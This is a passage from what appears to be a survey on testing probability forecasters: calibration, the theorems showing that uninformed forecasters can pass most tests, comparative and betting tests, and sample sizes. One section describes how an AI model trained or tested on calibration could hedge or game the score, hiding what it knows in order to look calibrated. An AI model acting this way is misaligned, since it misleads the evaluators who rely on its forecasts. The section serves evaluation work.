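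Other work extends the idea beyond the Brier score. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) shows that any algorithm with low regret under a proper scoring rule can correct the original forecasts if a separate copy of the algorithm handles each forecast value. *Calibeating for general proper losses* (2026) gives a single algorithm that works for several families of scores, including the squared and logarithmic scores.

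In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart show that a calibration guarantee under the Brier score carries over to all bounded proper scoring rules, but a calibeating guarantee may not, because different scores can rank two ways of sorting days differently. They give an example with two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom calibeats the other under the Brier score but not under a different proper score. They fix this by grouping days by both the corrector's forecast and the original one, and calibeating that finer grouping.

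### What a calibrated record is evidence of

Outcome feedback can therefore produce calibration without any knowledge of what causes the outcomes. As Foster and Vohra put it, a calibration test cannot distinguish a forecaster with no meteorological knowledge from one who knows the true probabilities. If a judge thinks that a forecaster is either a good meteorologist or someone who hedges, a calibrated record does not change her odds between the two, because both would almost certainly be calibrated in the long run. A miscalibrated record would be evidence against both. This supports Seidenfeld's conclusion for a different reason from his, which is that both forecasters can achieve calibration whatever they expect of themselves.

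Checking calibration on particular kinds of days does not solve the problem, because an uninformed forecaster can run a separate copy of its method for each kind, such as one for days after rain and another for the rest. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) notes that this works for any fixed number of overlapping groups, with one copy for each combination, although the number of copies doubles with each new group. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that an uninformed forecaster can even be calibrated on every selection of days that a computer program could make. That guarantee covers the past record in the long run, but there is no date after which the next forecast is guaranteed to be good.

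Hart's bound guarantees an uninformed forecaster an average gap below 10 points after 1,000 days, even in the worst possible weather. In a city with a stable climate, such a forecaster can do better by learning the base rate within a few months and quoting it every day, so a smaller gap doesn't show a judge that the forecaster is informed. Foster and Hart accordingly say that the good calibration of well-known forecasters should not surprise anyone. Their examples include the news site FiveThirtyEight, whose 107,962 forecasts of 10 percent came true 9 percent of the time. They don't claim that such forecasters hedge, and they note that evaluators also use the Brier score.

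Calibration is useful to people who rely on a forecast even when it shows little about the forecaster's knowledge. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales model was miscalibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than the model suggested. When the company switched to a calibrated and far more accurate model, it lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra.

Calibration is better evidence of knowledge when the forecaster had no feedback. Hedging and calibeating depend on earlier outcomes, so neither can help with a batch of questions answered at once. A forecaster needs luck or prior knowledge to be calibrated on such a batch, even if that knowledge is only how often such events happen.

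## Whether a test of the record can expose a forecaster who knows nothing

An uninformed weather forecaster can pass a calibration test by hedging. If it knows which test it will face, it can also pass a very wide class of harder tests, such as those that check for streaks, trends and seasonal errors, or that combine hundreds of such checks.

### The testing game

Before the first day, the tester chooses a rule for deciding from the forecasts and outcomes whether the forecaster passes, and tells the forecaster the rule. Each day the forecaster announces a probability of rain, which it may draw at random, and then sees whether it rained. An *informed* forecaster knows and announces the true chance of rain given everything that has happened so far. An uninformed forecaster doesn't know this chance and chooses its forecasts only to pass the test.

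The tester doesn't want to fail informed forecasters. Her test *passes the truth* with probability 1 − ε if an informed forecaster passes with at least that probability, whatever process produces the weather. The condition covers every process because the tester doesn't know the true one. An uninformed forecaster can pass the test *ignorantly* if it can choose its forecasts at random in a way that will probably pass, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

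Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an uninformed forecaster can pass any test that reaches its verdict after a fixed number of days and is likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. If the test passes the informed forecaster with probability 1 − ε, the uninformed one can pass with the same probability, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. With ε at 5 percent, a pass therefore multiplies the odds that the forecaster is informed by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

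In a one-day test with ε at 5 percent, the tester can fail a forecaster on a wet day only if the forecast chance of rain was 5 percent or less, and on a dry day only if it was 95 percent or more. Anyone who says 50 percent passes. Over many days, the tester can choose which sequences of weather fail each *theory*, meaning a full set of probabilities for each day after every possible past. The theory must give those sequences a total probability of at most ε. Sandroni used a minimax argument, like Hart's proof in the previous section, to show that the forecaster can draw its theory at random so that, whatever the weather, the drawn theory fails with probability at most ε. As Foster and Vohra explain, the argument works because a lottery over possible processes is itself a possible process. A forecaster could announce any such lottery's own probabilities, and the tester would have to pass it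 with probability at least 1 − ε, so no lottery can defeat every forecaster.

A forecaster who knows nothing can easily pass some tests, even without randomising. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider a tester who compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain. Their uninformed forecaster says 100 percent if its forecasts so far add up to less than the number of wet days, 0 percent if they add up to more, and 50 percent if the two are equal. This means it says 50 percent on the first day and then always predicts, with certainty, the same weather as the day before. The total of its forecasts always differs from the number of wet days by exactly one half, so after 100 days its average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by half a percentage point.

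A tester can't set a fixed pass mark with a proper scoring rule either, because the best attainable average score depends on how unpredictable the true process is. A Brier score of 0.16 is the best anyone can expect in a city where each day has an independent 20% chance of rain, but it is poor where satellite pictures reveal whether it will rain the next day. Foster and Vohra make the same point about the logarithmic score. Proper scores can show which of two forecasters did better, but not that either one knows the true probabilities.

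### Tests with no deadline

Sandroni's theorem covers tests with a fixed end. Ehud Lehrer had already shown in 2001 that even unlimited data can't expose an ignorant forecaster if the calibration test selects days by past outcomes, such as all days that follow two wet ones. He constructed a forecasting rule that passes almost surely, whatever the weather, even if the tester draws her test at random from a known distribution. His rule needs no randomness because the tester commits to her selections before the forecaster chooses the rule. In ordinary calibration, she selects days by the forecasts themselves, so her selection changes with the rule.

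Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests of any form that meet three conditions.

- The test passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, where ε need not be small.
- The test is *future-independent*: whether the tester fails a forecaster on a given day depends only on outcomes so far and on predictions about days up to that point.
- The forecaster knows the test, or knows the odds if the tester picks one at random.

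An uninformed forecaster can then pass with a probability arbitrarily close to 1 − ε. This holds however long the tester waits before failing a forecaster, provided that any failure comes on a definite day. The theorem also covers a tester who compares the forecasts with copies in which each probability is moved a few points towards the middle of the scale, and checks which set gave the outcomes the higher probability.

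Fines don't separate informed forecasters from uninformed ones. Suppose the tester pays a fee for the forecasts and fines the forecaster $1,000 if they fail a test that an informed forecaster fails at most 5 percent of the time. An informed forecaster expects to lose at most $50 in fines and will accept any fee above that. An uninformed forecaster who judges the contract by the worst possible weather will accept the same fees.

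Keeping the test secret helps only if the forecaster cannot guess how the tester chooses it. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy has a positive chance of passing every future-independent test that passes the true probabilities half the time. But a forecaster who knows the odds of each test being chosen in effect faces one test, a mixture of them all. If each test passes the true probabilities, so does the mixture.

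In *Many inspections are manipulable*, Shmaya (2008) removed the requirement that failure come on a definite day. The verdict may depend on the whole endless record, as it does when a test requires that the frequencies eventually match the forecasts. He requires only that the forecasts concern a limited number of days ahead and that the test be *Borel*, a condition satisfied by any rule built from checks on finite records in countably many steps. An uninformed forecaster can again pass with a probability as close to 1 − ε as it likes. Using the axiom of choice, Shmaya also constructs a non-Borel test that no uninformed forecaster can be sure of passing, but nobody could carry it out.

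He also shows why the limit on how far ahead the forecasts reach is necessary. Suppose that the forecaster must say each day how likely it is that rain will fall on infinitely many days, and passes if its answers converge to the truth. An informed forecaster passes with probability one, but every uninformed strategy has some sequence of wet and dry days on which it passes with probability at most one half. The tester could never reach a verdict, however, because the test requires an infinite record.

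### Demanding a complete theory

The theorems need not apply if the forecaster hands over its whole theory before the first day, because the tester can then use its predictions for pasts that never occurred and for days still to come. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that some such tests pass the true theory but defeat every uninformed strategy. Their method assigns each theory a set of outcome sequences that has probability one under that theory but is small in the topological sense that Belot used. The tester rejects the theory if the actual sequence is not in its set. Their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics do not settle. Olszewski and Sandroni later found a test that does not need this assumption.

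These tests require a lot of the forecaster and may take an extremely long time to expose one who knows nothing. Foster and Vohra note that in one version, an uninformed forecaster fails after finitely many days, but the number of days depends on the forecaster and can be enormous. The topological guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the topologically small set of sequences on which an uninformed forecaster may still pass can include every sequence with a long-run frequency of rain.

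*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) describes a simple test. The tester picks one sequence in advance, such as rain every day. She finds the first day by which the forecaster's theory gives unbroken rain a probability below 5 percent, and fails the forecaster if it has rained every day up to and including that day. Such a day always exists because the forecaster may not submit a theory that gives any single endless sequence a positive probability. A theory that days are independent, each with a 50 percent chance of rain, fails if it rains on all of the first five days, which has probability 1/32 under that theory. If the forecaster draws its theory from a finite list, a long enough run of rain would discredit every theory on it, so Pomatto and colleagues call the test nonmanipulable.

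An uninformed forecaster could easily pass this test. It could submit the theory that rain is certain for a million days and that each later day's weather is like a fair coin toss. Only 1,000,005 wet days in a row would expose the forecaster, so it would pass even if a dry day in the first million refuted its theory. Calling the test nonmanipulable means only that some finite record would expose the forecaster, and such a record may never occur.

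Pomatto and colleagues also connect testing with the merging of opinions, in which compatible forecasters come to agree as they see the same evidence. They let forecasters hold probabilities that are only finitely additive, which drops the rule for infinite sums that Dawid's theorem needed. If the tester must allow all such theories, an uninformed forecaster can pass any test that the true theory would pass, even when it submits a full theory. If she allows only theories that merge with every distribution absolutely continuous with respect to them, there is a test that an uninformed forecaster cannot manipulate. The tester can therefore hope to expose an uninformed forecaster only in a setting where opinions would also merge.

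### Limiting the theories allowed

The tester can also rule out some theories from the start. Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Jonathan Weinstein allow only theories under which a forecaster can learn the process from data and new evidence eventually has little effect on predictions about the distant future. The forecaster must name a date by which it will have learned enough to predict future frequencies precisely. An informed forecaster can meet its date, but no uninformed one can be sure of doing so. But the tester will also fail an honest forecaster whose subject always leaves more to learn.

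Olszewski and Sandroni show that an uninformed forecaster can still pass even if everyone knows that the chance of rain stays within some interval, such as 20 to 80 percent. Their result no longer holds if the chance always stays outside some interval, such as 40 to 60 percent. The minimax argument then fails because an even lottery between chances of 30 and 70 percent gives a 50 percent chance, which is not allowed.

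A simple test works if the chance of rain is never between 40 and 60 percent. Each forecast must favour rain or dry weather by at least 60 to 40, and the tester counts how often the favoured weather occurs. Over 1,000 days, an informed forecaster expects at least 600 successes and has less than a 0.1 percent chance of getting fewer than 550. An uninformed forecaster, averaged over all possible sequences of weather, has less than a 0.1 percent chance of reaching 550. The test works because it requires discrimination, the ability to tell days when rain is likely from days when it is not. But if some days have a 50 percent chance of rain, the test will fail forecasters who know that.

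A restriction can also make the forecaster unnecessary. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that if the tester knew that all days were independent with the same chance of rain, she could estimate that chance from the data herself. If the restriction is false, a forecaster can exploit it. For example, investors who rate fund managers by the Sharpe ratio (the average return above a safe rate, divided by its variability) assume that returns follow a normal or lognormal distribution. Foster and Vohra describe how managers can use derivatives to hide large risks in rare losses and look good for long periods.

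### Bringing in a second forecaster

If one of two forecasters is informed, a tester can compare them without a full theory or any restriction on the weather. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) compare the probabilities that the two gave to the outcomes. In the city where each day repeats the previous day's weather with 80 percent probability, suppose the informed forecaster uses this fact and the uninformed one always says 50 percent. If 24 of 30 days repeat the day before, the informed forecaster gave the record about 325 times the probability that the other did (1.6²⁴ × 0.4⁶). The test can reach any desired precision within a fixed time. If the two sets of forecasts are nearly identical, the tester cannot tell from the record which forecaster is informed, but then loses little by choosing the wrong one.

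*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008), by Feinberg and Stewart, uses *cross-calibration*, which checks each forecaster's calibration on days grouped by the others' forecasts, as in the earlier example of the rival with satellite pictures. The informed forecaster is sure to pass regardless of what the others do, and an uninformed one fails for all but a topologically small set of true processes.

A comparative test depends on at least one of the forecasters being informed. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2009 that if none is, the forecasters can independently produce false forecasts that pass the test. Feinberg and Stewart's modified test can prevent several uninformed forecasters from all passing, but only by failing some informed ones. The tester must also keep the forecasters apart, because one who sees a rival's forecasts in time can copy them. Foster and Vohra observe that a forecaster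 who knows both the rival's method and the comparison rule is in effect facing a known test, so the impossibility results apply again.

Results on comparing forecasters matter more for Seidenfeld's question than the impossibility theorems do. Sandroni's theorem extends Seidenfeld's pessimism about calibration to every finite test of a single record, but a user choosing between two forecasters can still learn from their records which one to prefer.

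### Limiting the forecaster's computation

The existence theorems do not limit how much computation an uninformed forecaster may need. Fortnow and Vohra (2009) designed a test that runs in time proportional to the length of the record, but that an uninformed forecaster can pass only if it can factor large numbers. The tester reads the outcomes as a coded number followed by its proposed factors. Multiplying the factors to check them is easy, but no one knows a fast way to find them. The tester fails any forecaster that did not give high probability to correct factors when they appeared. An informed forecaster passes because it knows the process that produces the factors, while an uninformed one would have to compute them.

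Weather records don't contain factorisations, so this test is no use for ordinary forecasts, but it shows that passing an arbitrary test may take far more computation than running it. Foster and Vohra conclude that a tester should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. A forecaster who knows nothing can still pass a calibration test with little computation, because the hedging method in the previous section needs little more than a running count for each forecast value.

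### Gaming a calibration score on a short record

A forecaster can improve its calibration score without a minimax strategy. Seidenfeld gives the case of a forecaster whose 50 percent forecasts have come true only 47 percent of the time. If it knows that it will rain tomorrow, it can improve its calibration by giving rain a 50 percent chance.

Suppose the record consists of 100 forecasts of 50 percent, with 47 wet days, and it rains on the next day. If the forecaster truthfully says 100 percent, the new forecast has no error, but the old group stays three wet days short of the 50 that its forecasts implied. If the forecaster says 50 percent, the group has 48 wet days out of 101, only two and a half short. Murphy's formula then gives the following figures.

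| Forecast for the certain rain | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00089 | 0.00275 | 0.2475 |
| 50% | 0.00061 | 0 | 0.2500 |

The false forecast cuts the calibration error by almost a third. After six such days, the group would have 53 wet days out of 106, and the forecaster would look perfectly calibrated even though it hid what it knew on all six days.

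The Brier score removes the incentive to hedge. Each forecast adds its own squared error to the total regardless of the earlier record, so the truthful forecast adds 0 and the false one adds 0.25. In Murphy's decomposition of the score, hedging reduces calibration error by 0.0003 but loses nearly 0.0028 in discrimination.

### Which results apply to an AI model

The impossibility theorems describe what a forecaster could do if it knew the test, saw outcomes as it went along and could randomise. Whether they apply to an AI model depends on how its developers build it and what information it receives during the test.

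If developers freeze a model before the test and never show it the outcomes, it can't adjust its forecasts in response to them, so without knowledge it can't be sure of passing a calibration test. Its forecasts would have to be near 100 percent to pass if every event happens and near 0 to pass if none does. No batch of forecasts does both, so no uninformed strategy can pass more than half the time on every possible set of outcomes. The tester must choose nearly independent questions, however, because an honest forecaster of the coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed would give every toss a 50 percent chance of heads and fail too.

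A model whose parameters never change can still hedge if its prompt contains its track record, because a hedging rule is itself fixed code. But fixed code lets a tester run the model on invented pasts and collect the kind of counterfactual predictions that Dekel and Feinberg's test uses, which human experts rarely provide. She can also change the past forecasts in the prompt while leaving the outcomes and the weather data alone. This would change a hedger's next forecast, but it would also change the forecast of a model that adjusts for its earlier errors to become more accurate.

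Training a model to maximise a calibration score can lead it to game the score without any intention to deceive, because training favours whatever scores well. Suppose there are 1,000 independent questions, half with a 90 percent chance of "yes" and half with a 10 percent chance. A model that assigns each question its correct probability has an expected calibration error of 0.00018, all of it from chance. If it assigns 50 percent to every question, the error halves to 0.00009, because chance errors average out better in one large group than in two smaller ones. The score therefore rewards the model for giving both groups the same probability, even though its expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25. Freezing the model afterwards would keep it from learning to hedge further but would not restore the distinctions it had learned to suppress.

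The theorems apply most directly to a model that adapts during the test, either by updating its parameters or by reading past outcomes. If the model can also randomise and knows the test, it has a strategy for passing any test covered by Sandroni's theorem, though it may lack the computing power to find that strategy. It easily has enough computing power to hedge its forecasts so that they come out calibrated. The tester therefore needs a rival's forecasts, collected before either forecaster sees the other's. If the model's Brier score is no better than that of a rival who always forecasts the base rate, the tester has no reason to prefer the model, however well calibrated it is.

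## How much a record of limited length can show

A forecasting record can mislead even when the forecaster isn't gaming the test, because chance moves observed frequencies away from the true ones. Most records are short enough for this to matter. The sample sizes below show how much a record can show if nobody tries to manipulate it.

### What a few hundred forecasts can establish

Suppose a forecaster has given a 90 percent chance to each of 100 independent events. If 90 percent is right, the number that happen has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3 and a 97 percent chance of falling between 84 and 96. Any count in that range is compatible with calibration, but also with a good deal of miscalibration. If exactly 90 of the events happen, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 82 to 95 percent. The Philadelphia forecasters' largest error was at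 90 percent, where rain followed 34 of 41 forecasts, leaving seven dry periods. Perfectly calibrated forecasters would expect about four, but they would still see seven or more about 11 percent of the time.

To fix a frequency near *p* to within a margin *m* at 95 percent confidence, a judge needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

independent forecasts. For a frequency near 90 percent and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is about 860. Halving the margin multiplies the number by four. The judge also needs this many forecasts at each value she wants to check, so a record that covers the whole scale from 0 to 100 percent must be several times longer.

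Checking small probabilities even roughly takes a long record. Suppose a forecaster says 1 percent and the judge wants to know whether the true rate is 2 percent. She accepts a 5 percent risk of failing a forecaster who is right, and wants an 80 percent chance of catching one whose events happen twice as often as stated. The usual normal approximation gives about 800 forecasts. The event should then happen about 8 times if the forecaster is right and 16 times if the true rate is double. Telling 0.1 percent from 0.2 percent takes about 8,000 forecasts, the number needed to expect the same 8 or 16 events. The Brier score helps little, since saying 1 percent when the true rate is 2 percent worsens the expected score by only 0.0001.

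If an event never happens in *n* independent trials, the record gives only an upper limit on its rate. If the rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 forecasts of 0.1 percent and no events, the true rate could still be 1 percent, ten times the forecast. The same limit applies when people estimate the risk of a catastrophe from the fact that none has happened so far.

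| Aim | Independent forecasts needed, about |
|---|---|
| Fix a frequency near 90% to within 5 points | 140 |
| Fix a frequency near 90% to within 2 points | 860 |
| Fix a frequency near 90% to within 1 point | 3,500 |
| Tell 1% from 2% | 800 |
| Tell 0.1% from 0.2% | 8,000 |
| Show that a rate is below 0.1%, if the event never happens | 3,000 |

### Certifying calibration

Finding no significant miscalibration in 100 forecasts is weak evidence of calibration, because the test would probably have missed an error of several percentage points. To certify calibration, a judge must show, at a stated error rate, that the true frequencies on a stated class of questions lie within a stated margin of the forecasts. A forecaster whose record shows no significant error would pass an ordinary test, but it fails certification unless the record also rules out errors larger than the margin.

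Certification also takes more forecasts than the formula above gives. With 860 forecasts of 90 percent, the judge's confidence interval is 4 percentage points wide, so it fits between 88 and 92 percent only if the observed frequency is almost exactly 90 percent. A perfectly calibrated forecaster needs about 2,400 forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of passing.

When the record is very long, an ordinary test can reject calibration over an error too small for any user to care about. With a million forecasts of 90 percent, an observed frequency of 89.9 percent is more than three standard deviations from the forecast, so the test rejects calibration. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a standard check, groups forecasts into bins and measures how far the frequencies in the bins depart from the forecasts. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues,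 2022) criticizes it for this fault and adds that its result can depend on how the analyst draws the bins.

One method draws a band around the whole calibration curve that contains the true curve with at least 95 percent probability. Its only assumption about the curve's shape is that events with higher forecasts are at least as likely to happen as events with lower ones. The method sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and considers every block of neighbouring values. If few events happen in a block, that limits how high the true frequency can be at the block's lowest forecast and at any forecast below it. If many happen, that limits how low the frequency can be at the block's highest forecast and at any forecast above it. The band combines the tightest of these limits.

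Because there are so many limits, each must be very unlikely to fail. A record with 100 different forecast values has 5,050 blocks and two limits for each, so each limit can be allowed to fail only about 5 times in a million. This makes the band cautious. In simulations that met the assumption, it contained the true curve more than 99.8 percent of the time. Dimitriadis and colleagues say the band needs at least 5,000 observations to be usefully narrow.

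They applied the confidence band to three models that predict whether a baby will weigh less than 2,500 grams at birth, using a million American births from 2017 that they had not used to fit the models. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected all three, but the band showed how their calibration differed. For the best model, the band contained the diagonal everywhere, and for a forecast of 5 percent it put the true frequency between 4.6 and 6.7 percent. A doctor can decide whether an error of at most 1.7 percentage points matters, but the test's rejection alone doesn't give the size of the error. Another model, which treated the length of the pregnancy differently, was clearly miscalibrated above 20 percent. The third was miscalibrated below 10 percent, where most medical decisions would probably fall.

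### Why binned calibration error is too high in short records

Machine-learning researchers usually summarise calibration in one number, the *binned calibration error*, often called expected calibration error or ECE. They sort forecasts into bins, take the absolute gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin.

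In a short record, the binned error is above zero even for a perfect forecaster. Suppose 200 independent forecasts fall evenly into ten bins at 5, 15, 25 percent and so on up to 95, and every probability is exactly right. Each bin has only 20 forecasts, so chance moves the observed frequency several points above or below the forecast probability. The binned error uses absolute differences, so these deviations don't cancel out, and its expected value is about 7 percentage points. With 20,000 forecasts it would be about 0.7.

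Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating forecasters whose true calibration they had set, and found it most severe for perfectly calibrated ones. If the true gap in a bin is large, chance is about as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it, but if the true gap is zero, chance can only widen it. Binning can also hide errors, because forecasts that are too high cancel out forecasts that are too low in the same bin. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) analyses the two problems separately. Using more bins reduces the cancelling but leaves fewer forecasts in each, so the best number of bins grows with the length of the record.

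One remedy is to subtract the part of the error that chance would produce. For the squared version of the error, as in Murphy's formula, this means replacing (*f* − *o*)² in each group with

(*f* − *o*)² − *o*(1 − *o*)/(*n* − 1).

In the first section's record of 25 days, the raw calibration error was 0.016, all of it from the 90 percent group. The correction reduces that group's squared gap from 0.04 to 0.017. It also makes the other two groups' values negative, because their frequencies matched the forecasts more closely than they usually would by chance. The corrected total is −0.009. A true calibration error cannot be negative, but an unbiased estimate of it must sometimes fall below zero to average zero for a perfect forecaster. On this estimate, the 25 days give no evidence of miscalibration.

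Roelofs and colleagues propose another estimator, which puts equal numbers of forecasts in each bin and keeps adding bins for as long as the frequency of the event rises from each bin to the next. It did better than the subtraction method for miscalibrated models and worse for perfectly calibrated ones. The choice of estimator had practical consequences. When they used the standard binned error to choose between ways of recalibrating ten image classifiers, it picked the best method for only three of them, compared with seven for the new estimator. (They had to estimate which method was best by fitting curves to the data.)

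Certifying that a forecaster is calibrated requires an upper limit on the calibration error as well as an estimate of it. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides an interval for the squared error. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by learning a correction on one part of the record and measuring how much it improves the forecasts on another. A badly learned correction can only lower this estimate, so a value near zero may mean that the forecasts are calibrated or that the correction was poor. The method is therefore more reliable for showing miscalibration than for showing calibration.

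### Betting against the forecaster

All of these methods assume that the length of the record was fixed in advance. People who follow a live record usually check it repeatedly and stop when something seems wrong. If a judge applies an ordinary 5 percent test after every 100 forecasts, up to 1,000, and fails the forecaster the first time the test rejects calibration, she will fail a perfectly calibrated forecaster about 19 percent of the time.

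Betting solves this problem. Like the sceptics in Vovk's method, an opponent starts with one dollar, bets at the stated odds and never goes into debt. If the forecasts are right, its wealth is a martingale, called a *test martingale* when used this way, and its chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. To see why, suppose the opponent stops as soon as it has 20 dollars. Its expected wealth on any later date is still one dollar, because all its bets were fair. Since its wealth is never negative, a probability above 1/20 of having reached 20 dollars would make its expected wealth more than one dollar.

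This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. As *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains it, the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) recounts that Ville also proved that an event has probability zero exactly when some betting strategy would make a bettor infinitely rich if the event happened. A coherent forecaster gives probability zero to its own lasting miscalibration, so some strategy would make an opponent infinitely rich if that miscalibration occurred.

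Suppose a forecaster says 90 percent every time, the true chance is 80 percent, and the opponent bets as if it knew this. The opponent's wealth is multiplied by 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 when the event happens and by 0.2/0.1 = 2 when it does not. By the forecaster's own probabilities the bet is fair, since 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. Under the true probabilities, the logarithm of the opponent's wealth grows on average by

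0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044

per forecast. Reaching 20 dollars requires growth of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 67 forecasts at this rate. Luck makes a large difference. After exactly 67 forecasts the opponent has at least 20 dollars only if 14 or more of the events failed to happen, and on average 13.4 fail.

The opponent will not usually know the true chance. If it bets as if the chance were 70 percent, it needs about 160 forecasts to reach 20 dollars. If it bets as if the chance were 60 percent, it loses money over time even though the forecaster is overconfident. It can instead estimate the chance from earlier outcomes, for example with the rule (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *r* of the *n* earlier events happened. If 80 percent of the events happen, it reaches 20 dollars after about 120 forecasts.

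The same bets can also support a claim of calibration, by giving a range for the true frequency. A separate opponent bets against each possible true frequency, and all of them use this learning rule. The frequencies whose opponents have never reached 20 dollars form an interval that, with 95 percent probability, contains the true frequency at every point in the record. After 1,000 forecasts with 900 successes, the interval runs from about 86 to 93 percent. An ordinary interval, valid only if the judge had planned to stop at 1,000, runs from 88 to 92 percent. Being able to check the record at any time therefore makes the interval nearly twice as wide.

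Recent papers try to reduce this loss of power. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) argues that betting tests often lose a lot of power when the maximum length of the record is known. Its method tracks, as the data arrive, what a conventional test at that maximum length is likely to decide. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) keeps the bets but lowers the threshold, because in many applications the true chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is well below 1 in 20. Ville's bound is nearly exact when the opponent bets forever and wins in small steps, but a short record ends before some of the false alarms that the bound allows for would occur.

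Comparing two forecasters takes far less data than showing that either is calibrated. The opponent's wealth in the example is the likelihood ratio between a forecaster who says 80 percent and one who says 90. After about 67 forecasts, this ratio typically reaches 20 to 1 in favour of the first, which is enough to answer Seidenfeld's question of which to prefer. Showing that the first forecaster's 80 percent is accurate to within 2 percentage points would take at least 1,500 forecasts. When forecasts vary from question to question, *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives an interval for the average difference between two forecasters' scores that stays valid whenever the judge chooses to stop.

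### Sequential tests on weather and inflation

Betting tests also work for forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, where the forecaster gives a probability for every range of values. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, check where each outcome falls in the forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, about a tenth of the outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, about a tenth in the next, and so on. The forecaster's opponent uses past outcomes to estimate which parts of the distribution come up too often, then bets on those parts.

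In simulations with 360 forecasts, when the judge could stop as soon as the wealth reached the threshold, this test detected miscalibration about as often as conventional tests did. When she looked only at the final wealth, it detected miscalibration less often than they did.

A study of forecasts for 22 German weather stations shows the advantage of watching continuously. Over the full test period of about five years, wind gusts at Schwerin were spread almost evenly across the day-ahead forecast distributions, and an opponent betting against the forecasts finished with almost nothing. A judge who looked only at the end would have found nothing wrong. But at the end of 2011 the opponent had turned one dollar into more than ten million. The forecasts had been biased in one direction until then and in the other afterwards, so the errors cancelled over the whole period. The opponent had learned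 to bet on the first bias and lost the money when the bias reversed. The peak is a valid reason to reject calibration, because Ville's inequality covers the whole path of the opponent's wealth. A fall in that wealth is not evidence of calibration, since it may only mean that the errors have changed.

In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied the method to inflation forecasts made 1 to 12 months ahead for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple models were mostly well calibrated. Bayesian vector autoregressions, more elaborate models that forecast many economic series together, were overconfident, most severely around the financial crisis in the United States and the rise in euro-area inflation after the pandemic. Tests on the full sample often missed such episodes. Forecasts that look well calibrated on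 average over twenty calm years and two bad ones may therefore still be overconfident in a crisis, when some users rely on them most.

An opponent can also concentrate its bets on cases where it suspects an error. In the city where rain follows rain 80 percent of the time, a forecaster who always says 50 percent is calibrated overall, so betting the same way every day gains nothing. An opponent who bets only after wet days, using an 80 percent chance of rain, needs about 16 such days to reach 20 dollars at the average growth rate. *Bet on Features* (2026) develops this kind of audit for forecasts of quantiles, such as the level that demand should stay below nine times in ten. The audit can test whether the forecasts hold overall, or across cases that differ in one or many recorded features.

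### Correlated questions

These betting tests do not require independent events if the forecaster learns each outcome before making its next forecast. Wet days may come in long runs, but the next bet is still fair if the forecaster's probability is right given everything that has happened. The forecast errors are then uncorrelated, as in the martingale theorem, even if the events are correlated.

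A batch of questions answered before any outcome is known lacks this protection. Suppose two questions depend on the same coin toss, and the forecaster correctly gives each 50 percent. An opponent starts with 1 dollar and bets on "yes" for both, so that each "yes" multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and each "no" by 0.5. If it treats the questions as separate rounds, it ends with 2.25 or 0.25 dollars, each with probability 1/2. Its expected wealth is 1.25 dollars, although the forecaster made no mistake. To keep the bets fair, it can divide its money between the two questions instead of reinvesting the winnings from one in the other.

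Correlation also reduces the information in the record. Suppose *n* questions with the same forecast come in groups of *k*, with correlation ρ between the outcomes in a group and none between groups. The variance of the observed frequency is then 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent questions, so the record carries the information of only

*n*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent questions. For 200 questions in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.3, this is 200/3.7, or about 54. If the forecasts are all 90 percent, the judge can fix the frequency only to within about 8 points, whereas 200 independent questions would have given her about 4.

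Adding questions on the same subjects adds little information. With a correlation of 0.3 within groups, expanding the 20 groups from 10 questions each to 50 gives a record of 1,000 questions but the information of only about 64 independent ones, and no number of extra questions can raise that total above 67. The judge needs more groups, meaning more elections, wars or company results that do not depend on one another. This matters for forecasting tournaments, which often ask many questions about one event. The correlation itself is hard to estimate from 20 groups, so a cautious judge would treat each group as little more than one observation.

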